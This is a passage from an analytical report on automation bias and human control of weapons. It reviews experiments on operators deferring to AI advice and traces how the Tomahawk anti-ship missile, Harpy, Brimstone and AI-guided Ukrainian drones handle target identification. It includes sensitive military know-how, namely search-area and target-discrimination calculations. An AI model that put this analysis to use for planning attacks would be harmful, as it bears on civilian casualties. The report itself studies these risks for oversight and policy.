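Earlier research on automation bias in weapons used small, specialised groups. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied people who redirected missiles in flight with the help of a computer. In 2004 she warned that under time pressure people tend to stop looking for information that contradicts a computer's solution.

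In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied who is most prone to automation bias by running the aircraft task with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time.

How readily participants followed an AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers trust AI more without teaching them when it fails.

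The curve is weaker evidence about experts than about beginners, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the researchers' knowledge questions correctly. The models also account for only a small part of the differences between answers. The curve shows how often people changed their minds, including when they changed a wrong answer to a right one.

People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. Harder rounds also made people more likely to switch, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. An operator who is poorly trained or has only a blurred image is therefore more likely to defer to the machine and less able to tell whether it is right.

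### Why watching reduces awareness

Participants in the aircraft task had to study each picture themselves, but a supervisor may not have to do anything similar. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, examined what happens when a machine takes over the thinking. Their participants worked on a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. When the expert system failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those with low situational awareness took longer.

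Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to compare the alternatives and remember why one was better, while someone who receives a route from a computer only has to judge whether it looks reasonable. When the computer fails, the person who relied on it has to start the comparison from the beginning.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) extended the idea to three jobs that automation leaves to people. A supervisor watches a machine and takes over when necessary, a monitor scans instruments for a critical event, and a passive information processor accepts or rejects decisions made by another person or a computer. Military writers would place the passive information processor "in the loop", but Kaber and Endsley count the job as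 out-of-the-loop work because the person does not plan or choose anything.

They consider people badly suited to all three jobs. Someone monitoring automation may have little to do and still have too many indicators to watch. Automation can also hide the evidence that something is wrong. In one of their examples, an autopilot compensated for a failing engine on a Boeing 747 so well that the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

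Kaber and Endsley tested whether people would stay involved if they shared the work with a computer. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving across a screen towards its centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to decide which to deal with first. Kaber and Endsley divided the job into monitoring the screen, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. They created ten levels of automation by giving each function to the student, the computer or both.

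Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation stopped three times at random, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. These questions correspond to Endsley's three levels of situational awareness.

Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to generate strategies, possibly because this overloaded them. But the number of boxes that reached the centre was highest when students worked entirely by hand, and fell as automation increased.

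The results suggest that software may help a weapon crew more by automating the aiming and launch sequence than by asking the crew to compare their own plan with a computer's. Because the experiments used coloured boxes, they do not show how well a crew would judge a real target, which could be a civilian aircraft.

### Better routine performance, worse recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results followed that order. A correlation of +1 means that a result rose consistently with automation, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

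| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

People generally performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it suddenly stopped and they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

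The researchers also looked for a point at which the damage increased. Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry one out. Six experiments compared automation that only helped people to understand a situation with automation that also recommended or chose an action. More automation was associated with better routine performance (a correlation of +0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The researchers concluded that people who choose actions themselves keep the understanding they need when the machine fails.

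Their conclusion makes sense, but only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is an average of two results and less reliable than it looks. It supports a warning about software that recommends targets, but an army can't use it to predict how much worse its operators will become.

Five of the eleven experiments that measured awareness found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. In one of those two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), participants also reported a higher workload with more automation. Automation may help awareness when the task is too demanding to do by hand, because it frees people to look at the whole situation.

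Whether more automation is worth it therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm the failures do. Suppose a crew that chooses its own actions handles 90 of 100 cases correctly while its equipment works, and 80 of 100 when it fails. With more automation it handles 97 of 100 while the equipment works but only 40 of 100 when it fails. These numbers are illustrative. If the automation fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the crew does better overall with more automation as long as

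7(1 − *p*) > 40*p*

This is true if the automation fails in fewer than about 15% of cases. If a mistake during a failure does 20 times as much harm as a routine mistake, because it may bring down a friendly aircraft, the 40 becomes 800. More automation is then worthwhile only if it fails in fewer than about 0.9% of cases. A weapon can therefore raise a crew's average score on a test range and still be too unreliable for crowded airspace.

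The experiment closest to an attack decision is *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), which compared manual control with two levels of automation. At the lower level, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. At the higher level, the whole task was automatic. Both levels reduced tracking errors, but pilots who kept the release decision responded faster on a monitoring task than those under full automation.

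The pilots' faster response is a practical reason, separate from any moral one, to leave the release of a weapon to a person. But it shows only that the pilots were more alert, and an alert pilot could still approve a target that the computer had misidentified.

### How far the results apply to soldiers

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel with no experience of the task, and three used experts, such as pilots or air traffic controllers, in realistic simulations. Expertise did not noticeably change the pattern, but three experiments are too few to be sure that it never would.

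Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They would rather derive design principles from evidence collected in complex work. The Patriot shootdowns are a good example of this complexity, since they had several causes besides the operators' decisions.

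This objection is a good reason not to apply the correlations directly to a missile battery, but it does not show that military operators are safer than students. Real crews have more training, but they may wait weeks before anything goes wrong, whereas students who experience three failures in ten minutes know that another may come soon.

The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong far more often than a usable military system's would be. According to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' figure of 8.3% could therefore have been higher with a system that had been right for months. None of the experiments described here tested this with soldiers.

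The aircraft experiments also did not test errors of omission. Participants always answered before receiving advice, so they could not miss something because the AI had failed to mention it. A reviewer who sees only the targets that software has selected always faces that risk, because objects the software missed never appear on the screen.

### Remedies

After 2003, Patriot's instructors tried to remedy the problem by letting trainees experience failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this approach in 2008 with 24 people who used a decision aid in a simulated process plant. Participants who had experienced failures during training checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but the training did not remove the problem completely. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so it is unclear whether it would also help people take over after a complete breakdown.

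Telling operators how reliable a system is has a smaller and less consistent effect. In the nine-country experiment, describing an AI as extensively tested made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers. The description mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average, while the others mostly followed their existing opinion. The cadets responded more strongly. An honest description must also include the conditions in which the tests no longer apply. A recognition system tested in the desert may deserve less trust in a town, even if the display still shows its overall score.

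A more demanding approach is to make people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Both aircraft experiments required this of every participant. This may help explain why the cadets made so few errors, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the size of the effect is unknown. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best design measures make people think critically and verify the output independently.

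People can verify automated advice only if they have information independent of it. In the hardest aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not confirm whether the advice was correct. The researchers therefore excluded these rounds from their measure of automation bias. A weapon operator is in the same position if the only evidence for a target is the software's label, as the Patriot crew was with the Tornado. A second look at the same screen would add very little.

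Better displays have helped experienced crews. The US Navy tested a prototype decision aid with eight expert teams who managed threats near a coast from a ship's combat centre. With the prototype, the teams identified more critical contacts early on, took more defensive action against imminent threats and spent less time asking one another to clarify what was happening. Unlike the student experiments, this one tested people on a version of their actual job, although eight teams is a small sample.

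Explanations of the AI's reasoning are less dependable. Some developers want to add dashboards that show how a system reached its conclusion. Puscas supports the aim but warns that the dashboards complicate the interface, which can weaken human control. According to Romeo and Conti, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An operator with seconds to decide may not have time to read an explanation.

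Reducing the workload should also help, because people relied more on advice when the task was harder. But the harder aircraft rounds combined shorter time limits with more hidden features, so they don't show how much extra time alone would help. Automation can free up time, since participants in the meta-analysis generally reported less work as automation increased, but if commanders use that time to give each operator more weapons to supervise or more targets to approve, the operator has less attention for each one and may be no better prepared to catch a mistake than before.

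## Weapons that search for their target after launch: the anti-ship Tomahawk, Harpy and Brimstone

In the experiments on supervised automation, a person watching a screen could catch the machine's mistake. Some missiles and drones fly beyond the range of the launching crew's sensors and search for the target themselves once they arrive, so nobody can catch their mistakes and the commander has to rely on what he or she knew at launch. Armed forces build these weapons for reach and endurance, for example to hit a ship over the horizon or to wait for an air-defence radar to switch on.

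Three weapons of this kind had very different histories. The US Navy withdrew the anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile after about a decade. The Israeli Harpy drone is still on sale after some 40 years. In Afghanistan, the Royal Air Force (RAF) could not use its Brimstone missile as designed, and had it rebuilt so that a person could guide it.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk and the moving target

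The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile entered service on American surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a hobbyist's history, explains that the navy wanted to hit Soviet warships at least 250 nautical miles (463 km) away, but no shipboard sensor could find and identify a target at that distance.

Engineers derived the anti-ship Tomahawk's guidance from that of the shorter-range Harpoon. Hatch, Luber and Walker call the Harpoon a "launch and leave" weapon in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*. It flies a planned course at very low altitude and needs nothing more from the ship that fired it. Near the target area it switches on a radar, searches, and locks on to what it detects.

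By then the target has moved. Suppose a patrol aircraft reports an enemy ship travelling at 25 knots, or 46 km per hour, and then loses sight of it. The ship may turn in any direction, so it can be anywhere in a circle around its last known position:

radius = position error at the last sighting + speed × time since then

If the sighting was exact, the ship can be 23 km away after 30 minutes, and the circle of its possible positions covers about 1,700 square km. Doubling the delay quadruples the area. The last column of the table assumes one other ship for every 1,000 square km, an illustrative figure.

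| Time since the last sighting | Radius | Area | Other ships inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 km | 190 km² | 0.2 |
| 30 minutes | 23 km | 1,700 km² | 2 |
| 60 minutes | 46 km | 6,700 km² | 7 |
| 90 minutes | 69 km | 15,000 km² | 15 |

A missile flying at about 500 knots needs half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles, and the sighting is already old at launch. According to Naval Gazing, the navy cut the delay between sensor and firing ship from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour, so the sighting could be nearly 90 minutes old when the missile arrives. If the missile can't tell ships apart and is equally likely to meet any of them first, it attacks the right one about one time in three after 30 minutes and one time in 16 after 90.

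An inexact first sighting makes the problem much worse. The U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985), an article on over-the-horizon attacks, applies the same calculation to an enemy ship that intelligence has placed 1,000 miles away, to within about 100 miles. Even before the ship moves, that error means it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 100,000 square km.

The circle is a worst case, since warships rarely turn at random. The navy's computers projected each ship's track from its estimated course and speed, and planners chose the flight path that gave the missile the best chance of detecting the target and no merchant ships. But a captain who suspects that an aircraft has spotted the ship has good reason to change course.

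The navy added two more safeguards. The missile flew a search pattern to make up for errors in position, and this used so much fuel that its effective range was about 250 nautical miles, although it could fly 450. It also carried a receiver to detect radar emissions characteristic of the intended target. That check worked only if the target was transmitting, although ships tend to switch on their radars when they detect an incoming missile. Naval Gazing mentions reports that the receiver recognised only the height-finding radar of the Moskva class, of which the Soviet Union built two ships.

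The Soviet navy guided its missiles more directly, using aircraft to spot the target and send corrections to the missile after launch. American submarine doctrine ruled this out because submarines depend on stealth, so the American commander could not update the attack.

### Why the US Navy withdrew it

In one simulation in the 1980s, the navy's side fired 139 of the missiles. Seventeen hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships, which leaves 61 that hit nothing. The navy had wanted 90% to hit the original target. Naval Gazing gives these figures without a source, so they are only a rough indication. If they are right, about one in ten of the missiles that hit a ship hit a neutral one.

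The anti-ship Tomahawk left service in 1994, and the navy converted its stock for attacks on land, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Weapon of Choice* says the missile's career was short because the fleet of the time could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and because a fast ship could travel a long way while a subsonic missile was in the air. Naval Gazing adds that the navy was quick to discard the missile once the Cold War ended. Neither cites a navy document that gives the reason.

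Officers worried about hitting the wrong ship. The 1985 article asked whether the navy had spent millions on a missile it could not use at sea, and whether anyone would know if friendly or neutral shipping was close to the target. It listed evasive answers its author had heard, including "We don't need eyes because other shipping shouldn't be there." It also described how, during the 1941 battle against the German battleship Bismarck, British warships trained their guns on an American coastguard cutter looking for survivors of a convoy, and identified it only at the last moment. The article proposed sending a drone to find and look at the target before anyone fired.

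But this worry was probably only part of the reason. In the simulation, 122 missiles failed to hit the intended target, and only eight of those hit neutral ships. In a war with the Soviet Union, the wasted missiles might have mattered more to the navy than the neutral ships. Once that war became unlikely, the navy faced smaller conflicts in waters busy with merchant traffic, where even a few such hits would have been very hard to justify. Both problems arose because nobody could identify the ship the missile had found.

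The surveillance network the navy had built for the missile turned out to be more useful than the missile. During the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition used the network to enforce a blockade of Iraq. The data were as old as before, but ships and aircraft went to the suspicious vessels and crews boarded them. An hour-old position is good enough for deciding where to look, because whoever arrives can see whether the ship is the right one.

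Commanders can redirect later Tomahawks in flight. The Block IV version, which the fleet received in 2004, has a two-way satellite link for sending it new coordinates, according to NAVAIR, the navy's aviation command. In January 2015 the destroyer USS Kidd fired one at a moving ship. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015), drawing on a statement by the manufacturer, Raytheon, reports that a surveillance aircraft tracked the ship and sent its position to a control centre in California, which passed it on to the missile. If the last update arrives one minute before impact, a ship at 25 knots can have moved less than 800 metres, and the circle in which it could be shrinks to about 2 square km. But an aircraft must stay close enough to see the target, and the link must keep working under jamming. The navy is also adding a seeker for ships to a newer version, which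 was still in development according to the fiscal 2024 report of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office.

Navies can also make up for uncertainty about the target's position by firing more missiles. CIMSEC (2024), a publication of the Center for International Maritime Security, argues that the circle should be compared with the area a whole salvo can sweep. Missiles flying side by side can search so much water that a warship can do almost nothing to escape them. This answers the objection that the target will have moved, but it does not help with identification, since a salvo that sweeps more water also passes over more other ships. The argument is strongest in open ocean when planners know a hostile fleet is sailing alone.

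### Harpy and the radar that has to transmit

Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it with its warhead. A crew launches it from a canister on a truck or ship. It flies to the area on its own and searches for emissions from air-defence radars. When it detects a radar, it homes in on the signal and can strike from directly above.

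Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), claims that Harpy and the related Harop drone can fly for up to nine hours. Each has a wingspan of just under seven feet and carries a warhead of more than 30 pounds (14 kg), according to Breaking Defense (2026). The publication reported in June that IAI was offering them to the US military.

Harpy's endurance is useful against mobile air-defence batteries. A battery's crew can keep its radar off until an aircraft comes near, so an attacker may know which district the battery is in but not its exact location. A cruise missile needs coordinates, but IAI advertises that an operator can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". If the crew keeps the radar off all day to avoid the drone, the attacker still gains something, because the battery can't use that radar to guide missiles at aircraft.

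Harpy is easier to accept than a drone that hunts for vehicles because its target class is narrow. An air-defence radar has to transmit to work, and its signal can identify the type of radar. A bus or a fishing boat emits no similar signal, and the people who operate a military radar are nearly always soldiers. The commander therefore knows before launch most of what there is to know about whether this class of target is military.

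Which radars the Harpy attacks depends on the signals it accepts. IAI's brochure advertises a seeker with "wide RF coverage", meaning that it can detect radars on many radio frequencies. That helps against an enemy with many kinds of radar, but airports, weather services and ordinary ships use radar too. A signal also does not always show which side the radar belongs to. In Iraq in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that hit a working air-defence radar belonging to an American Patriot battery. If both sides own the same model of radar, a drone that recognises the model can make the same mistake, and it has no pilot aboard to check the target.

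The radar signal also carries no information about the surroundings. A crew may have parked the radar on an empty hill or beside a hospital, and it transmits the same way from both, but whether a strike is proportionate depends on the difference. The small warhead limits the harm but does not prevent it if people are standing next to the truck. The commander can judge the risk only for the district as a whole, and that judgment becomes outdated during the flight. A commander who studies a valley at six in the morning and launches then may cause a strike there at three in the afternoon, when the roads and markets are full.

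### The dispute over whether a person is involved

IAI has described Harpy in contradictory ways. In 2015 a spokeswoman told the legal scholar Dan Saxon by email that a person always took part in acquiring targets and that current systems had no loitering mode. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) contrasted her account with the company's promotional video, in which Harpy loiters for many hours and operates autonomously while "detecting, engaging and destroying" radars. He concluded that the last human decision is to launch the weapon, not to choose a target. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, cited Harpy as an example of a robotic weapon in use with a degree of autonomy and lethality.

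The company's later material supports Saxon. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, describes a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies, attacks and destroys enemy radars. IAI has reasons both to emphasize and to play down Harpy's autonomy, which attracts military buyers but alarms lawyers, so neither the brochure nor the emails settle the question alone. But Harpy's design also supports the brochure's description. It waits for hours for a radar whose position nobody knows, then attacks it in fire-and-forget fashion, so it does not need a person to select the target and is an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms.

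*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, an academic study, found that makers of loitering munitions usually say that an operator authorises each strike, watches through a data link and can call off the attack if conditions change. The study treats Harpy as an exception.

IAI lists both "man in the loop" and fully autonomous operation as options for a newer model, the Mini Harpy, which carries a camera as well as a radar-seeking sensor. If the link is working, an operator could see a hospital beside the radar. But the drone can also operate without an operator, and an outsider who finds the wreckage can't tell which mode the crew chose. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), from the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, gives this uncertainty as one reason why reports that armies have used autonomous weapons remain contested.

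### Brimstone before Afghanistan

Britain developed Brimstone to destroy columns of tanks. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron's weapons leader, lists requirements that include minimum work for the crew, several kills in one pass, and use at night and in any weather. One aircraft could carry up to 12 missiles. Each missile scanned the ground ahead with a small radar as it flew, and its software detected and classified vehicles.

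Nobody guided the missile after launch, but the crew set its limits beforehand. They entered the target's position, the points at which the search should start and stop, and a point at which the missile would destroy itself if it had found nothing. They also chose one of three patterns of attack:

- In a point attack, all the missiles search the same small area.
- Against a column, each missile takes a different vehicle in the line, according to the order of release.
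- In an area attack, the software gives the missiles separate patches of ground to search.

In the RAF's trials in 2005, 21 of 22 missiles hit. The trials included moving targets and salvos, but Mulholland does not mention any civilian vehicles in them.

Brimstone needs far less time to reach its target than the Tomahawk did. For example, a missile that flies 12 km at 400 metres per second arrives after 30 seconds. A vehicle driving at 50 km per hour can move about 420 metres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of only about half a square kilometre. In a desert, that circle may contain nothing except the target, but in a town with 100 vehicles per square kilometre it contains about 55 other vehicles.

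In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents drove the same pickups as everyone else. Defense Media Network explains that a school bus full of children looks much the same on Brimstone's radar as a pickup full of fighters. The rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may use force, required a person to watch the target until impact. A fire-and-forget missile could not meet that requirement, however accurate it was.

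In 2008 the RAF obtained urgent funding to change Brimstone's seeker, adding a "man-in-the-loop" to reduce the risk of targeting errors and collateral damage (FlightGlobal, 2008). In the laser mode, an operator points a laser at a vehicle and the missile homes in on the reflected light. If children walk up to the vehicle, the operator can steer the missile away by moving the laser spot. MBDA (2018), the missile's maker, advertises this control as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

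The modified missile entered service in December 2008, according to CSIS. Sources differ on whether the RAF first fired it in Afghanistan that year or in 2009. The later date seems more likely, since the RAF's Tornado jets were not due to arrive there until early 2009.

The laser mode lacks some of what the original designers wanted. Someone must keep the target in view until impact, which cloud or dust can prevent, and one operator can normally guide a missile to only one target at a time. The operator can also misidentify a vehicle, as the Vincennes crew misidentified an airliner despite having correct data. But the operator sees the target within seconds of the strike and can look at the people around it, which the radar can't do.

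### The salvo in Libya

Engineers kept Brimstone's radar when they added laser guidance. MBDA (2025) lists three modes: laser guidance for static targets, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget against several targets at once. An aircraft can therefore carry one type of missile for very different situations, and the crew decides how much autonomy it has.

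The RAF first fired a radar-guided salvo of Brimstone missiles in combat on 15 September 2011, during NATO's campaign in Libya. Until then, British crews had fired Brimstone one missile at a time with laser guidance. Tornados flew to Sebha, in the southern desert, after reports that government troops were shelling civilians there. NATO had located a large group of armoured vehicles, and the crews fired about two dozen missiles at them. *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, the British government's announcement the next day, said that observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire and that the missiles had most likely destroyed or badly damaged others.

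The conditions were close to those Britain had designed the missile for. The vehicles were armoured, so few civilian vehicles could resemble them, and they stood together. Surveillance had identified the group before the crews arrived. In the Pentagon's terms the strike would probably count as semi-autonomous, because people had selected a specific group of targets and the missiles only divided the vehicles among themselves. If the vehicles had scattered into the town before the missiles arrived, the same salvo would have searched for any vehicle that fitted the radar's criteria.

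It is hard to tell how well the salvo worked. The announcement came before the damage assessment was finished and does not include what the other missiles hit. Seven or eight burning vehicles account for about a third of the missiles fired. Some missiles may have destroyed vehicles without setting them alight, or struck a vehicle that another had already hit. In September 2011, FlightGlobal reported MBDA's claim that the dual-mode missile had a success rate of more than 98% in Afghanistan and Libya. That claim appeared within days of the salvo and mostly covers single shots with an operator aiming the laser, so it reveals little about how the missile performs when it chooses among vehicles itself.

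### Target class, clutter and time

The risk that a searching weapon attacks the wrong object depends on a simple product:

wrong candidates = similar objects per square km × area searched

The first factor depends on the target class and on clutter, meaning nearby objects that the sensor could confuse with the target. The second grows with the time since a person last saw the target. A low value of one can offset a high value of the other, so flight time alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a weapon is.

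| | What the sensor looks for | Time since the last human look | Where mistakes are most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | A ship, with a check on its radar emissions | Up to about 90 minutes | Shipping lanes |
| Harpy | A transmitting air-defence radar | Up to nine hours, and possibly no look at all | Areas with friendly or civilian radars |
| Brimstone, radar mode | A vehicle | Under a minute if the crew sees the target at launch | Towns and busy roads |

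Brimstone has the shortest flight time of the three, but it caused the RAF the most trouble in Afghanistan, because vehicles are common there and its radar can't tell a fighter's vehicle from a family's. Harpy flies longest, but very few objects match what it looks for. The Tomahawk had a moderately broad target class and a long delay, which together made it too risky in busy waters. By this reasoning, a commander can reduce the risk by using fresher information, choosing a weapon with a narrower target class, or attacking where similar objects are rare. In Libya, the rarity of similar objects was enough to make the original Brimstone usable.

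The age of the information has to be measured from the last sighting, not from the launch. Brimstone can also be fired at targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight, in which case the crew relies on an earlier sighting by someone else. If that sighting was 20 minutes before launch and the missile flies for 30 seconds, the information is about 20 minutes old when the missile arrives.

The calculation leaves out bystanders near a correctly identified target. They do not resemble a radar or a tank, so narrowing the target class does not protect them. Their safety depends on where the weapon searches, for how long, and whether anyone can still observe the area and call off the attack. Harpy has the clearest target class of the three weapons but is the least able to account for bystanders, since its commander may never have seen the place where it strikes. A shorter loitering time would reduce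 the endurance that is its main advantage, but would keep the commander's judgment about the district more accurate. The Red Cross wants states to limit the area and duration of use of all autonomous weapons, and those limits address this risk directly.

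## Drones under radio jamming in Ukraine, and the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

The anti-ship Tomahawk and Harpy search for their own targets because the targets are too far away for their crews to see. The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine can usually see the target through the drone's camera until enemy jamming cuts off the video. Pilots therefore need a drone that can finish the attack without them.

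Both armies have met this need mainly with last-stage guidance, software that steers a drone onto a target its operator has already chosen, even after the radio link fails. But on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no radio link killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian officials say its software chose what to attack.

### Ways around the jamming

Jamming along the front is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Autonomy is only one response. Russia was the first to use large numbers of fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that jammers can't affect. Their pilots see the target until impact, so the commander loses no situational understanding, but the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches. Russia also uses mesh networks,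 in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, and relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February.

Ukraine has put more effort into software aboard the drone. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, dates both sides' growing interest in machine vision, software that recognises objects in a camera picture, to mid-2023 or earlier. Ukrainian units now use more than 70 systems that rely on AI and machine vision to strike targets, according to *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Brave1 is the government's defence-technology cluster.

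### From designation to impact

In the standard arrangement, what the operator knows changes at each step:

1. The operator flies the drone towards an area where someone has reported a target. The camera shows what lies below, but the report may be old.
2. The operator finds an object and judges what it is. At this point he or she has the most specific information of the whole mission, including any people or civilian vehicles in the picture.
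3. The operator designates the object, and the software locks on to it.
4. The software steers the drone to the object. If the link holds, the operator can keep watching. If it fails, the operator knows only what was on the screen when it went dark.

A drone flying at 100 km per hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In the Pentagon's terms the weapon is semi-autonomous, because it engages only the target that a person selected. As with the laser-guided Brimstone missile, someone looks at the target seconds before impact. But the operator of a jammed drone, unlike Brimstone's, cannot steer the weapon away if children appear.

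Eighteen seconds is a small loss, so the quality of this attack depends mostly on the second step. The operator may have a poor picture, little time and a fading signal. Software may also have influenced the choice. Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*, a Bulgarian version of a 2026 New York Times profile, describes target recognition as the most useful job for AI in Ukrainian weapons at the time, for example helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank in a forest. A pilot who accepts such a hint has still selected the target, but automation bias can affect the selection. The experiments on aircraft identification suggest that people rely more on advice when the picture is hard to read.

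### Hit rates and scale

AI guidance appears to make drones much more accurate, though published figures start from different baselines. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* cites a 2025 CSIS report in which AI guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to as much as 80%. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, also gives about 80% with AI, but 30–50% without it. The first account puts the gain at three to four times, while the second implies that hits roughly double. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer with a commercial interest in the technology, claims that its module raises hit rates two to five times, which is consistent with both accounts.

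None of these sources describes a controlled comparison. Units may save guided drones for better pilots or easier targets, and pilots without guidance may fly where jamming is worst. But even a doubled hit rate matters to people living nearby, because a drone that misses still comes down somewhere with its warhead. An army with a hit rate of 15% causes between five and six misses for every hit, compared with one miss for every four hits at 80%. The hit rate doesn't measure whether the operator designated the right object.

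It is harder to tell how common such guidance is. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that Ukraine had about 10,000 drones with AI guidance, roughly 0.5% of the total. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS and wrote its report, estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought that year, about a million, to have AI guidance.

In September 2026 the defence ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could have been from 100 to 1,000 strikes a month or from 5,000 to 50,000. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) reports that in July the military's combat-data system logged more than 6,600 targets hit each day, or about 200,000 a month. AI-guided strikes would make up 0.5% of that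 total at 1,000 a month and 25% at 50,000.

The tenfold rise also suggests that Ukraine missed the goal Bondar described. If half of all successful drone strikes had used AI guidance in January, a tenfold rise would have required at least five times as many successful strikes overall.

Part of the increase may come from better record-keeping. Mission Control, the module in which units log their missions, received about 196,000 reports a month at the start of the year and more than 1.8 million in September, because the military introduced it widely only in March. The ministry did not name the source of its strike count, but if it used Mission Control, more complete reporting alone could account for much of the rise. The figure does support the conclusion that the ministry wants far more of these drones, which it said directly in the same announcement.

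### The September 2026 trials

The announcement accompanied the first large trial of automatic guidance under a single scenario, with seven companies taking part. Each drone had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six teams passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

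If every attempt has the same chance of success *p*, and the attempts are independent, a product passes with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

A product that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 80% of the time passes in about 90% of trials. If every product hit three times in four, we would expect about six of the seven to pass. But with at most three attempts each, a mediocre product could easily have passed and a good one failed.

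The trial tested whether the drones could catch a moving vehicle. The published conditions don't mention jamming, decoys or any other vehicle on the range. If the target was the only vehicle in sight, the trial didn't show whether the drones could tell a military vehicle from a farmer's van. The RAF had the same problem telling vehicles apart with Brimstone in Afghanistan.

They also leave unclear whether a pilot or the drone selected the target. The ministry says the drone had to detect and acquire the vehicle. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the trial, adds that the drone had to do so by itself. If a pilot first pointed out the vehicle, the trial tested only last-stage guidance, but if the drone found it without help, the trial also tested target selection, and the same product could attack whatever vehicle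 it found first.

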